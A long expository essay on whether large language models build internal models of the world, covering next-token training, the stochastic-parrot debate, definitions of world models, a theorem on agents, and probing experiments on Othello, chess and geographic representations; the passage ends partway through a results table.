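# Whether large language models have a model of the world, and how their errors compare with the hypothesis-testing of scientists

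## How language models are trained, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Companies have built assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on these networks. The assistants write computer programs, answer exam questions and hold conversations, but they also make false statements in the same confident prose as true ones. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a network can acquire, mainly from text, a model of the world that the text describes. Such a model is, roughly, an internal representation that preserves how things are arranged and on which the network's success depends.

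Many people on both sides treat language models' false statements as evidence about whether the models have a model of the world. This evidence is less direct than it seems, because a network may represent a fact correctly and still state it wrongly, and whether anything checks the statement is a separate matter.

### Predicting the next token

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on these networks, explained in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) that programmers write fairly few lines of code to specify how the network learns, while its trillions of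 weights come from the data.

Language models read and write tokens, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. During training the network receives a stretch of real text and computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the prompt "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...". A reader expects "blue", "green" or "clear", not "refrigerator". Suppose that each word counts as one token and that a partly trained network gives these probabilities, which are invented. The last column shows the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that actually follows.

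| Candidate | Probability | Loss if this is the true next word |
|---|---|---|
| clear | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| blue | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| green | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| refrigerator | 0.00001 | 11.51 |

The rest of the vocabulary shares the remaining 0.40 or so. If the text continues with "blue", the loss is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. An optimization algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. Afterward, the probability of "blue" might be 0.21 and the loss 1.56. A single adjustment improves the model very little, but training repeats the process across a corpus that often runs to trillions of words. Nobody has to label the answers, because the correct next word is the one in the text. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) call the procedure self-supervised for this reason, and give the loss its usual name, cross-entropy.

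The logarithm makes the loss large for confident mistakes, as the row for "refrigerator" shows. If a fraction q of all texts with this opening continue with a given word, and the network gives that word probability p, the average loss is −Σ q ln p, summed over all words. This sum is smallest when every p equals its q, so the best possible score goes to a network whose probabilities match what people write. The actual colour of Walden Pond affects the score only by influencing what people wrote about it. Much of the dispute is about how much information about the world reaches the network through people's writing.

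The computation between the incoming tokens and the outgoing probabilities matters most for the question of a world model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and revise that list at every layer based on the other tokens. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate this with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy". A mechanism called attention lets information about "class" flow into the numbers for "it", so that later layers can treat the two as linked. The numbers a network computes this way are its activations, which are new for each input, whereas its weights stay fixed once training ends. If a network represents the particular situation a text describes, researchers would look for that representation in its activations.

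The network outputs a probability for each possible next token. A separate procedure picks one, appends it to the text, feeds the longer text back in and repeats. Wolfram (2023) describes the aim as a "reasonable continuation" of the text so far. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which after the Walden Pond prompt is "clear". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, and produces "green" about one time in ten. A setting called temperature, written τ, adjusts the draw by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to one. At τ = 1 "clear" is three times as likely as "green"; at τ = 0.5 it is nine times as likely, and at τ = 2 only about 1.7 times. As τ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, and at very high values it approaches pure randomness. The same network can give different answers to the same question with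 no change in its weights, so it is risky to infer what the network represents from a single output.

### From predictor to assistant

Training on raw text produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner call "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". Given a question, a base model may continue with more questions, because web pages contain lists of questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on a curated set of prompts and good responses, from which it learns the form of a conversation, and then using human judgments about which of several responses is better.

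Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, described this second step in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Developers use people's judgments to train a reward function, a program that scores responses automatically. The language model then generates responses, and their scores determine how its weights are changed. After this, the network's probabilities favour the kinds of responses the raters liked, rather than estimating how a writer on the internet would continue a text. The raters' preferences include helpfulness and honesty, as far as they can recognise them.

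A more recent kind of training uses problems whose solutions can be graded. Sutskever explained it in a later interview, which Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*. The model writes a long chain of intermediate steps, perhaps thousands or hundreds of thousands, before it reaches a solution, and the solution's grade becomes the training signal for every step. Sutskever believes that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two models known for step-by-step reasoning, were produced this way. This training differs substantially from next-token prediction on existing text, because in mathematics and programming the grade can depend on whether the answer is right or the program runs rather than on whether the output resembles human writing. The grading is part of training, however, so when a user later asks the finished assistant a question, its answer isn't checked this way unless somebody has added a check.

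### Stochastic parrots, and the case against them

The best-known sceptical account, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), predates most of these developments. It argues that speakers share common ground, intend to convey something, and keep track of what the other person believes. Readers bring the same habits to any text in a language they know, so they find intentions and coherence even in text produced without either. The paper reprints a fluent question-and-answer text about a Russian mercenary group, which OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 produced from a short prompt. It calls such text only "seemingly coherent" because, on this view, the reader supplies the coherence. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine in its training data, "without any reference to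 meaning: a stochastic parrot".

In popular use, the phrase has become a charge of rote copying. Millière and Buckner note that the core concern was linguistic meaning, so evidence that models produce sentences absent from their training data does not answer it. The 2021 paper also claims that generated text is not grounded in "any model of the world", on the grounds that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and that the machine cannot do so. This seems a good reason to doubt that the text expresses an intention, but it is a weaker reason to deny that the network represents what the text is about, since a network could in principle represent a pond without meaning to tell anybody about it.

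Sutskever and Hinton argue the opposite, because they think predicting text well is so demanding. In the earlier conversation with Patel, Sutskever said that it requires understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He reasoned that the world and the people in it produce the statistical regularities in text, so a network that has to compress those regularities will do best by capturing what produced them. He applied this to people's thoughts and feelings too, which shape what they write and could therefore be deduced from it. Hinton made a similar case to the journalist Joshua Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*. He replied to those who call the systems glorified autocomplete that a really good autocomplete has to understand what people are saying, so training it to predict well means "forcing it to understand". ChatGPT had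 astonished him in a small test by explaining his pun "Fox News is an oxy moron", including the hint at the addictive drug OxyContin.

A simpler example supports the argument. In a story, Maria takes her keys out of her coat, leaves them in a drawer and hangs the coat in the hall. The story ends, "An hour later she found the keys in the ...". The best prediction is "drawer". To get such stories right in every wording and with any number of objects, a network would seem to need some record of where things are.

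Several people reject that conclusion. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who reviews the debate in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, cites the view that language models succeed by "approximate retrieval" from a vast store of training text. She also quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who hold that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". A blog post, *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023), objects for a different reason. Its author says that he, too, is doing glorified autocomplete for much of the time he spends in research meetings. If people can continue a familiar kind of conversation largely from habit, fluent continuation does not always require much understanding at that moment.

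This disagreement is old and continues. Mitchell reports that researchers in language processing split almost evenly in a 2022 survey on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Gary Marcus, in *The Pope appears to understand AI better than Geoffrey Hinton does*, a 2026 post mainly about consciousness, still contrasts a system that "effectively memorizes the entire internet" with a human who builds a mental model through experience. Sutskever still holds that training text is the world as people project it onto text, but he told Patel in the later interview that present models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for ten thousand hours and may be less able outside it than a classmate who practised for a hundred.

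### Why the training objective does not decide it

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because a language model learns to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does, and talk of reasoning or world models is a mistake. They argue, first, that the later stages of training optimize the network for things other than predicting the next token of existing text, and second, that the objective that shaped a system is not a complete description of what the system does.

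The second reason matters more because it also applies to base models. Millière and Buckner refer to an analogy with natural selection. Selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, and this belongs in any history of the eye, but someone who knew only this would not know that the eye has a lens or forms an image. Similarly, someone who knew only that a network has a low loss would know that it predicts well, but not how it does so internally.

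A world model would help prediction, but that does not show that training produced one, because other ways of predicting can also lower the loss. In the story about the keys, a rule such as "name the place that follows the last *left them in*" yields "drawer" without any record of the room. Mitchell describes a network trained to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs. It learned to treat rulers as a sign of malignancy, because malignant lesions in its training photographs more often had a ruler beside them. The network still did well by the measure used in training. Hinton's argument is also strongest for a perfect predictor. Actual networks fall short of that by an unknown margin, and their errors could fall in just the cases where local rules and a model of the situation give different predictions.

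Language models do more than look up stored answers. The philosopher Ned Block once imagined a machine that did only that, finding every reply in a giant table of possible exchanges. Language models do memorize some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that their capacity for memorization is limited and that they produce new text. A more serious suspicion is that they succeed on cases close to their training examples and fail on cases further away. Small changes in the wording of a task can make their performance collapse, which supports this suspicion. But a failure can also have causes unrelated to the ability being tested, so neither good nor bad answers are enough on their own to show whether a model has that ability.

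Some conclusions about language models can be reached without studying a trained network. Researchers have proved limits on what a transformer can compute under given constraints, and a philosopher who thinks that meaning requires an intention to communicate may need to know little about a network's internals to deny that it means anything. But determining whether a particular trained network represents the situation that a text describes requires controlled tests of its behaviour and examination of its activations.

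### The argument from made-up statements

Most people who doubt that language models have a model of the world came to that view through the models' errors rather than the mathematics of the loss. They asked an assistant for a reference or a biography and received one that was detailed, plausible and false, an error known as a hallucination. They concluded that the system has no model of the world because it makes things up. This assumes that anything with such a model would consult it before answering, and would stop, or at least hesitate, where the model lacked the relevant information.

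The reply is that most scientific hypotheses also fail, including many from the people who understood their subject best, and nobody concludes that those scientists had no model of the world. ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026) reports that Hinton made a broader version of this argument at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife. He said hallucinations do not prove a lack of understanding, because people also reconstruct memories and confabulate about things they believe they know. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who sat on the same panel, said the strength of science lies in its mechanisms for questioning and correcting claims, not in freedom from error.

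## What counts as a model of the world

Whether a false statement by a language model is evidence that it lacks a model of the world depends on what "model of the world" means. People use the phrase for anything from a stored map to a running simulation, and a network could have one without the other.

### From Craik to the present

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the idea its modern form in 1943. He suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* quotes his explanation that such a model lets the organism "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them", and act more safely as a result. For example, a person at a level crossing knows what the train would do to her without stepping onto the track. Craik's proposal requires that something in the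 head run parallel to events outside it, and that the organism be able to use it without acting. Researchers who ask about language models today often mean only the first requirement.

Early AI researchers built such models by hand. Marcus points out in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that Alan Turing's 1949 chess program kept a model of the game and updated it after every move. In the late 1960s, the program SHRDLU answered questions about blocks on a simulated table, such as whether a pyramid can support a block. Nobody managed to extend these handmade models to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. He held that "the world is its own best model", because a robot can look again instead of consulting a stored description. A language model without tools cannot observe the world this way, although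 it can refer back to its text.

Neural networks revived Craik's idea in a new form. A network can form an internal approximation of its training environment without a programmer designing that approximation. Researchers therefore have to agree on what counts as a model and find out whether a network has one.

### Five senses, from weakest to strongest

A lookup table pairs each question with a stored answer. It has no answer for a question that isn't in the table, and changing one entry doesn't affect the others.

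A collection of heuristics covers cases nobody listed in advance. For example, the *left them in* rule for the story about Maria's keys works for any place and any object. But no single rule represents the whole situation, and when two rules conflict, nothing in the collection determines which is right. Quanta Magazine compares such "bags of heuristics" to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and take it for a snake, a tree or a rope.

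The next sense is the first that most researchers would call a world model. Millière and Buckner, building on the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul, define it as a "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representation" of the things, relations or processes in a system's environment. For example, internal states a, b and c that stand for towns A, B and C preserve the structure of distances if a is closer to b than to c whenever A is closer to B than to C. Such matches are easy to find, because anyone free to choose the pairing can find one between the towns of France and the coins in a large jar. The definition therefore also requires that the system's success depend on the match, which rules out the coins because nobody uses them to find their way between towns.

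A representation must also be able to be wrong. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog whose neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state stood for whatever caused it, it would stand for "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. Many philosophers therefore add that a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and that it gets this function through selection by evolution or learning. On this account, a frog that snaps at a bee has misrepresented the bee as a fly. An error in a network's internal state can likewise be a misrepresentation, so it does not by itself show that the network represents nothing.

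Two further requirements give stronger senses of "world model". The first is coherence, which means that the representation must follow the rules of the whole domain. A chess position, for example, must be represented the same way whichever moves led to it. The second is that the system can run the model "offline", as Craik imagined, to work out what would follow from an action it has not taken or a condition that does not hold. It is convenient to rank offline use as the stronger requirement, but the two are separate, because a street map can be coherent without being something a system can run, and a simulation can run on rules that contradict one another.

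### Maps, orreries and simulators

*Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024), a lecture by an MIT computer scientist, ranks models by the questions they let someone answer and by how much work they leave to the user. For example, a printed map of the solar system lets a reader work out how many Earths would fit into Jupiter's red spot, or how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury is, though neither answer is written on it. It can't show where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a mechanical model with a crank that moves the planets along their orbits, can show that and when the next eclipse is due. But its gears fix the orbits, so it can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places. Only a gravitational simulation can, and it needs a computer and a careful statement of the starting conditions.

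Andreas places language models "somewhere between maps and orreries" when they generate text in the ordinary way. He thinks they begin to move higher on this scale when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps. He also notes that their maps may contradict themselves, like a chart of the planets that draws Mercury so large it would run into Venus. He wrote this in August 2024, before long chains of intermediate steps became a standard part of training, so his exception for models that use tools or intermediate steps probably covers more cases now.

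A difficulty for the whole comparison, which Mitchell raises in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, is that maps and orreries are useful only to someone who can read them. If a network contains a map, some other part of the network has to read it, and scientists do not understand well what does this even in the brain.

### Hard cases

A sailor uses a tide table as a lookup table. She can find the time of Tuesday's high water, but she learns nothing about a harbour that the table omits. The people who compiled the table calculated its entries from the motions of the Moon and the Sun, using a good model that the table itself does not contain. A language model could likewise give a correct answer by repeating the result of somebody else's model.

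A chess player who always castles early is using a heuristic that works well in most positions and badly in a few, and that requires looking at only a small part of the board. The same player may also picture the position and calculate three moves ahead when the game becomes difficult. Evidence that a system uses heuristics is therefore weak evidence that it uses nothing else.

The same object can be on different rungs of the ladder for different questions. An orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, is near the top for questions about timing because it is coherent and its owner can run it forward. It is much lower for questions about causes because nothing in it corresponds to gravity.

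A false model of the world still counts as a model. Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the centre and had the planets move on small circles, called epicycles, whose centres travelled around larger ones. Astronomers used it for centuries to calculate where a planet would appear on a given night. It preserved the structure of positions in the sky well enough to guide their predictions, but it had the arrangement of the solar system wrong. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) remark that what people call mental models of the world are strictly models of their theories about it, including superseded ones such as Ptolemy's.

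A cartographer who gets one street wrong on a city map still has a model of the city, because most routes planned on the map work. If the misplaced street joins its neighbours properly, the map is coherent but false. If two sheets of the map show the street running in different directions, the map is incoherent, even though one of the sheets may be right. Telling these two maps apart requires checking whether the errors fit together, because both maps could have the same number of errors.

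### The engineers' world models

Much current writing about "world models" uses the term in a different sense, which comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the results of its actions. There, a world model is a component that predicts what will happen next. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function T(s, a), which gives the probability of each possible next state when the system takes action a in state s. If state s is a cup at the edge of a table and action a is a push, T might give "on the floor" a probability of 0.9. A robot can apply T repeatedly to predict the results of different sequences of pushes, then choose a sequence before moving its arm.

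The label has since spread. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds it applied to models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. These do not all model the world in the same sense. World Labs, a company that builds such systems, classes many video models as renderers in *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026). A renderer can produce a flawless drone shot of a city without explicitly representing its three-dimensional structure, but the buildings fall apart when someone tries to drive between them.

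Yann LeCun's proposal belongs to this engineering project. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, summarises LeCun's 2022 paper, which contrasts "word models" with world models and argues that predicting tokens cannot yield the representations that planning requires. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, takes in an observation and an action and predicts an abstract representation of the next observation, which can leave out unpredictable detail, such as the position of every leaf on a windy day. According to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting instead that a world model will form by itself in a network trained on enough video, 3D simulation and other data besides text. LeCun's approach needs recorded observations paired with actions, and Dubois puts the supply at around a billion samples, compared with some ten trillion tokens of text.

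Dubois himself thinks the contrast is false, because a language model already fits the formal definition. The state is the text so far, the only action is to append a token, and the transition function returns the longer text. This is correct but settles little because, as Dubois acknowledges, the transition is trivial, and a program that appended tokens at random would fit the definition equally well. Even if LeCun is right about the best way to build a robot, a network trained on text could still represent the situation the text describes.

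### The argument that prediction requires a model

The case that Sutskever and Hinton make for language models comes down to three premises:

1. What people write depends on how the world is.
2. The best possible predictor of text exploits that dependence by representing the state of the world.
3. Training brings networks close to the best possible predictor.

If all three hold, trained networks represent the state of the world. Andreas gives a version of the second premise that can be written as an equation. A story describes a series of states that the writer knows and the reader has to infer. If s stands for a possible state, then

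P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | s, text) × P(s | text),

where the sum runs over all the possible states. Suppose that a story makes it 80 per cent likely that a door is locked, and continues "She pushed the door and it ...". If the word "held" follows with probability 0.9 when the door is locked and 0.05 when it is not, the best prediction for "held" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.73. (The numbers are invented.) Andreas says that inferring the state and simulating it forward may be the only way to generate text really reliably.

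The first premise is true only in part. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* objects that some physical tasks require a conception of the world beyond anything people can put into words. People also leave out what everyone knows, and they lie, write novels and repeat each other's mistakes. If people would write the same things in either of two possible states of the world, a network cannot learn from any amount of text which one is actual. A perfect predictor of human writing also has to predict common misconceptions as readily as facts. So the argument supports, at most, a model of those features of the world that affect what people write, and a model of what writers believe. That still covers a lot, since people have written about most things that matter to them.

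The second premise does not follow from the equation, which fixes only the number that an ideal predictor outputs. As with Maria's keys, a network could reach 0.73 by a local rule, such as an association between certain phrases and the word "held". Defenders of the argument can reply that a network cannot store a separate association for every text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of twenty tokens, far more than any table could hold, so a network has to compress. A compact representation of doors and locks would cover an enormous number of those texts. This rules out a lookup table, but heuristics also compress, and the argument does not show that a network must use such a representation instead of heuristics.

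As for the third premise, the loss is an average, and rare failures barely affect it. Imagine a network whose heuristics match a true model of the situation except at one token in 10,000, where they give the right token a probability of 0.01 and the true model would give it 0.9. The extra loss at that token is ln 90, or about 4.5. Averaged over the whole text, that is about 0.00045 per token, which would be hard to notice in the network's overall score. But a case that occurs once in 10,000 tokens occurs a hundred million times in a corpus of a trillion, so training does push the network towards getting it right. Whether the push is strong enough depends on the network's size, the optimization algorithm and the data.

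### What a theorem about agents proves

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reach a stronger conclusion about a different kind of system, an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. The agent sees the state in full and can eventually get from any state to any other. Each goal it is given is a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. They assume only that the agent is competent, meaning that for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have.

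Their theorem is that an observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp with unknown probability P. The observer offers the agent two ways to succeed. It can step left first, and then the lamp must light at most k times in 100 presses, or it can step right first, and then the lamp must light more than k times. A competent agent steps right when k is low and left when k is high. If it switches at about k = 70, the lamp lights roughly 70 per cent of the time, and the observer has learned this without seeing the lamp. In general the estimate P̂ satisfies

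|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 when n is 51 and at most 0.03 when n is 501. An agent that succeeds at longer tasks must therefore carry more accurate information about its environment. The paper presents this as an answer to Brooks, since an agent that generalises to long tasks must learn how the world works. It also reports tests of agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the competence assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

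*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The result also holds for agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half, and for agents that see only part of the state.

None of this carries over directly to language models. A base model has no goals and does not act to achieve any. Richens and colleagues also prove that even an optimal agent need not encode anything about the transition probabilities if its goals concern only the immediate outcome of its first action. Next-token prediction is similar in that it looks one step ahead. A predictor differs from such an agent because it outputs probabilities, but these are probabilities of text, and the theorem does not show that they contain a model of the world behind the text. Assistants trained on graded tasks and run as agents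 come closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions. Applying the theorem to one of them would require showing that the assistant succeeds across a wide enough range of goals in an environment of the right kind.

The word "contain" also has an unusual meaning here. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about what is inside the agent, and they point out that their proof shows that a world model exists in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. An impossibly large lookup table that listed a good action for every history and every goal would meet the theorem's conditions, and so would contain a world model in this sense. The result therefore does not show which rung of the ladder an agent occupies.

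### Whether a world model would be enough for understanding

Many people care about world models because they take them as a sign of understanding. The computer scientist Andrew Ng has cited a network that learned the board game Othello as a compelling demonstration that language models build world models, and he concludes that the models understand the world to some extent. Gupta and Pruthi reject this inference, arguing that tracking states and predicting how they change falls short of what people mean by understanding. They do not deny that AI systems could understand things.

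Gupta and Pruthi take one of their cases from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test whether a number is prime, someone adds that many dominoes to an input chain and tips the first. The falling dominoes then run through a network of loops that look for divisors, and a certain stretch of dominoes falls only if the network finds one. With 641 dominoes in the input chain, that stretch stays up. A perfect simulation of the machine would predict this and explain that no neighbouring domino fell, then explain the same about the neighbours of those dominoes, and so on. Gupta and Pruthi say that someone who stops there has missed the reason, which is that 641 is prime.

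One reply is that a world model may include abstract states, such as "the input is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that this makes the notion unfalsifiable. If a state can be anything, then whenever a model fails to capture some kind of understanding, its defenders can add a state that does. The objection is fair against someone who adds states after the fact to save a theory. It is weaker against a claim about a particular network, because researchers can look for a state that represents "prime" in the activations, change it, and see whether the network now predicts that the divisor stretch will fall.

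## Evidence that networks represent the situation a text describes

To show that a network represents a feature of a situation, such as where Maria's keys are, researchers need evidence that its activations carry information about the feature and that the network uses that information to produce its output. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, calls these criteria Information and Use. She takes them from the philosophy of cognitive science and works out how to test them in language models.

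Millière and Buckner illustrate both tests with grammar. The sentence "The keys to the cabinet ..." should continue with "are" because its subject is plural, even though the nearest noun is singular. To find out whether a network represents the subject's number, a researcher records the network's activations on many sentences and trains a probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry that information. The researcher then erases the information about number and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. If the verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, the network was using the erased information. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment with this result.

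### Why decoding proves little by itself

A probe is itself trained, so it may compute something that researchers then attribute to the network. For example, the list of moves in a board game determines the position on the board. If a network's activations stored only that list, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of the game and compute the position from the moves, even though the network never computed it.

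*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes this point more generally. Processing a sentence cannot add information, and under a mild assumption the activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence does. The paper concludes that researchers measuring this information should use the best probe they can build. But a network can make the information easier or harder to extract, and many researchers who look for world models care about this, so they often use a linear probe. For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products. It then picks the answer with the largest total. Such a probe has little capacity to work out the rules of a game.

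Researchers also train the same probe on an untrained network, which has the same design but random weights. If the probe does much better on the trained network, training must have made the information easier to read. But the network might not use the information, and only an intervention can test whether it does.

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), one of the earlier studies, tested whether probes could recover facts about a described scene, such as whether a chest was empty or contained a key, from the activations after each sentence of a short text. A later summary says that the activations encoded such facts "at least weakly". Games offered a cleaner test, because a program can compute the true state of the board after every move.

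### A network trained on Othello

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello games. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles, which starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times after it is placed, and the transcript doesn't record these changes.

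The training data consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable tiles was one token, and the network had to predict the next token. It received no rules, no picture of the board and no indication that the tokens for neighbouring tiles were related. After training, its most probable next move was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy. Another copy, trained on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 games by human players, with the rest kept for testing, made illegal predictions 5.17 per cent of the time.

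Memorization could not explain the result. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. When they tested the copy on games that began with C5, its error rate was 0.02 per cent. Some positions in those games can also arise from other openings, but the network's only input was sequences of moves, and none of the test sequences were in its training data.

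Next, the researchers trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20 per cent, compared with about 27 per cent on an untrained network. Adding one layer to the probe reduced the error to 1.7 per cent on the trained network, but only to about 26 per cent on the untrained one. The extra layer could not work out the board from just any record of the moves, so training must have changed the activations to make this possible.

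The intervention tested whether the network used its representation of the board. Suppose it is Black's turn and three consecutive tiles are, in order, empty, white and black. Black can play on the empty tile because that traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would trap nothing in that row. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified a single disc as the opposite colour, while the transcript stayed the same. They had to repeat the edit at several layers because later layers partly restored the original colour from unedited activations.

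They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board allowed eight moves, for example, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted an error for each illegal move included and each legal move left out. Over 1,000 cases, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors. Without the edit, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the same altered boards.

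The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce. The network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This is the most persuasive part of the experiment because no transcript in the training data could have led to these boards, yet the network still combined the altered tile with the others as the rules require.

### Mine, yours and the pieces of a chess game

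The linear probes had failed because of how the tiles were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify each tile as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with about 75 per cent for linear probes that classified tiles by black and white.

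Algebra explains the gap. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of m and t gives the right colour in all four cases. So a network that stores m and t separately has the information needed to determine a disc's colour, but a linear probe can't extract the colour from it. A probe's failure may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong categories.

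The linear code also made interventions simpler. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues took the "mine" direction, a fixed list of numbers, from the probe and added a multiple of it to the activations at each layer. The network then made an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, and the network then averaged 0.02 errors.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. This became more common towards the end, and it suggests that the network does not always work out the whole board before finding the legal moves. They suggest that simpler rules may suffice when few tiles are empty. Yet editing the network's representation of the board in these late positions still changed its predictions as expected,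 with 0.112 errors on average. The network seems to use both this representation and some shortcuts, and other researchers argue that the representation itself is the product of many separate heuristics.

Random games are unusual text because their moves are not chosen to achieve anything. The linear method had worked poorly on the copy of Othello-GPT trained on human games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that this was because there were too few games. He trained networks on 16 million human chess games as plain strings of characters. His larger network had 50 million weights, far fewer than a commercial language model, and 99.8 per cent of its moves were legal. In a sample of 100 of its games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

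Karvonen's linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of twelve kinds of piece. They were right 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 74.7 per cent on an untrained network. For the intervention, he found a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the activations, but not from the transcript. After this edit, 92 per cent of the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece, compared with 40.5 per cent for the unedited network, which typically failed by moving the missing piece. The edit also blurred the positions of other pieces, which may account for some of the remaining illegal moves.

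The network had also learned about the players' skill. A linear probe could tell games by weak players from games by strong ones with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent on an untrained network. Information about skill helps predict moves because weak and strong players play differently. When Karvonen added a "high skill" direction to the activations, the network's win rate against a chess program rose from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent in games that started with 20 random moves. He suggests that after such an opening the network predicts the moves of a poor player. If so, its bad moves in these games partly reflect a correct prediction of how people play, rather than the limit of what it can compute about chess.

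These early experiments establish that next-token prediction can produce a world model in the minimal sense, but they used networks trained on a single game, with fixed rules and a complete record of the moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the Othello work to seven language models, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, after training them on the game. Yuan and Søgaard report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with very similar features. The result therefore doesn't depend on the design of one small network, though it is still limited to a game.

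### Places and dates in models trained on ordinary text

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a literal map of the world in Llama-2, a family of language models trained on general text. They ran the names of almost 40,000 cities, lakes, buildings and other places through each model and recorded the activations. They then trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from the activations for some of the names, and tested it on the rest. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for three sets of dates.

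They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. These are the results for the largest model, which has 70 billion weights.

| What the probe predicted | R² |
|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.835 |
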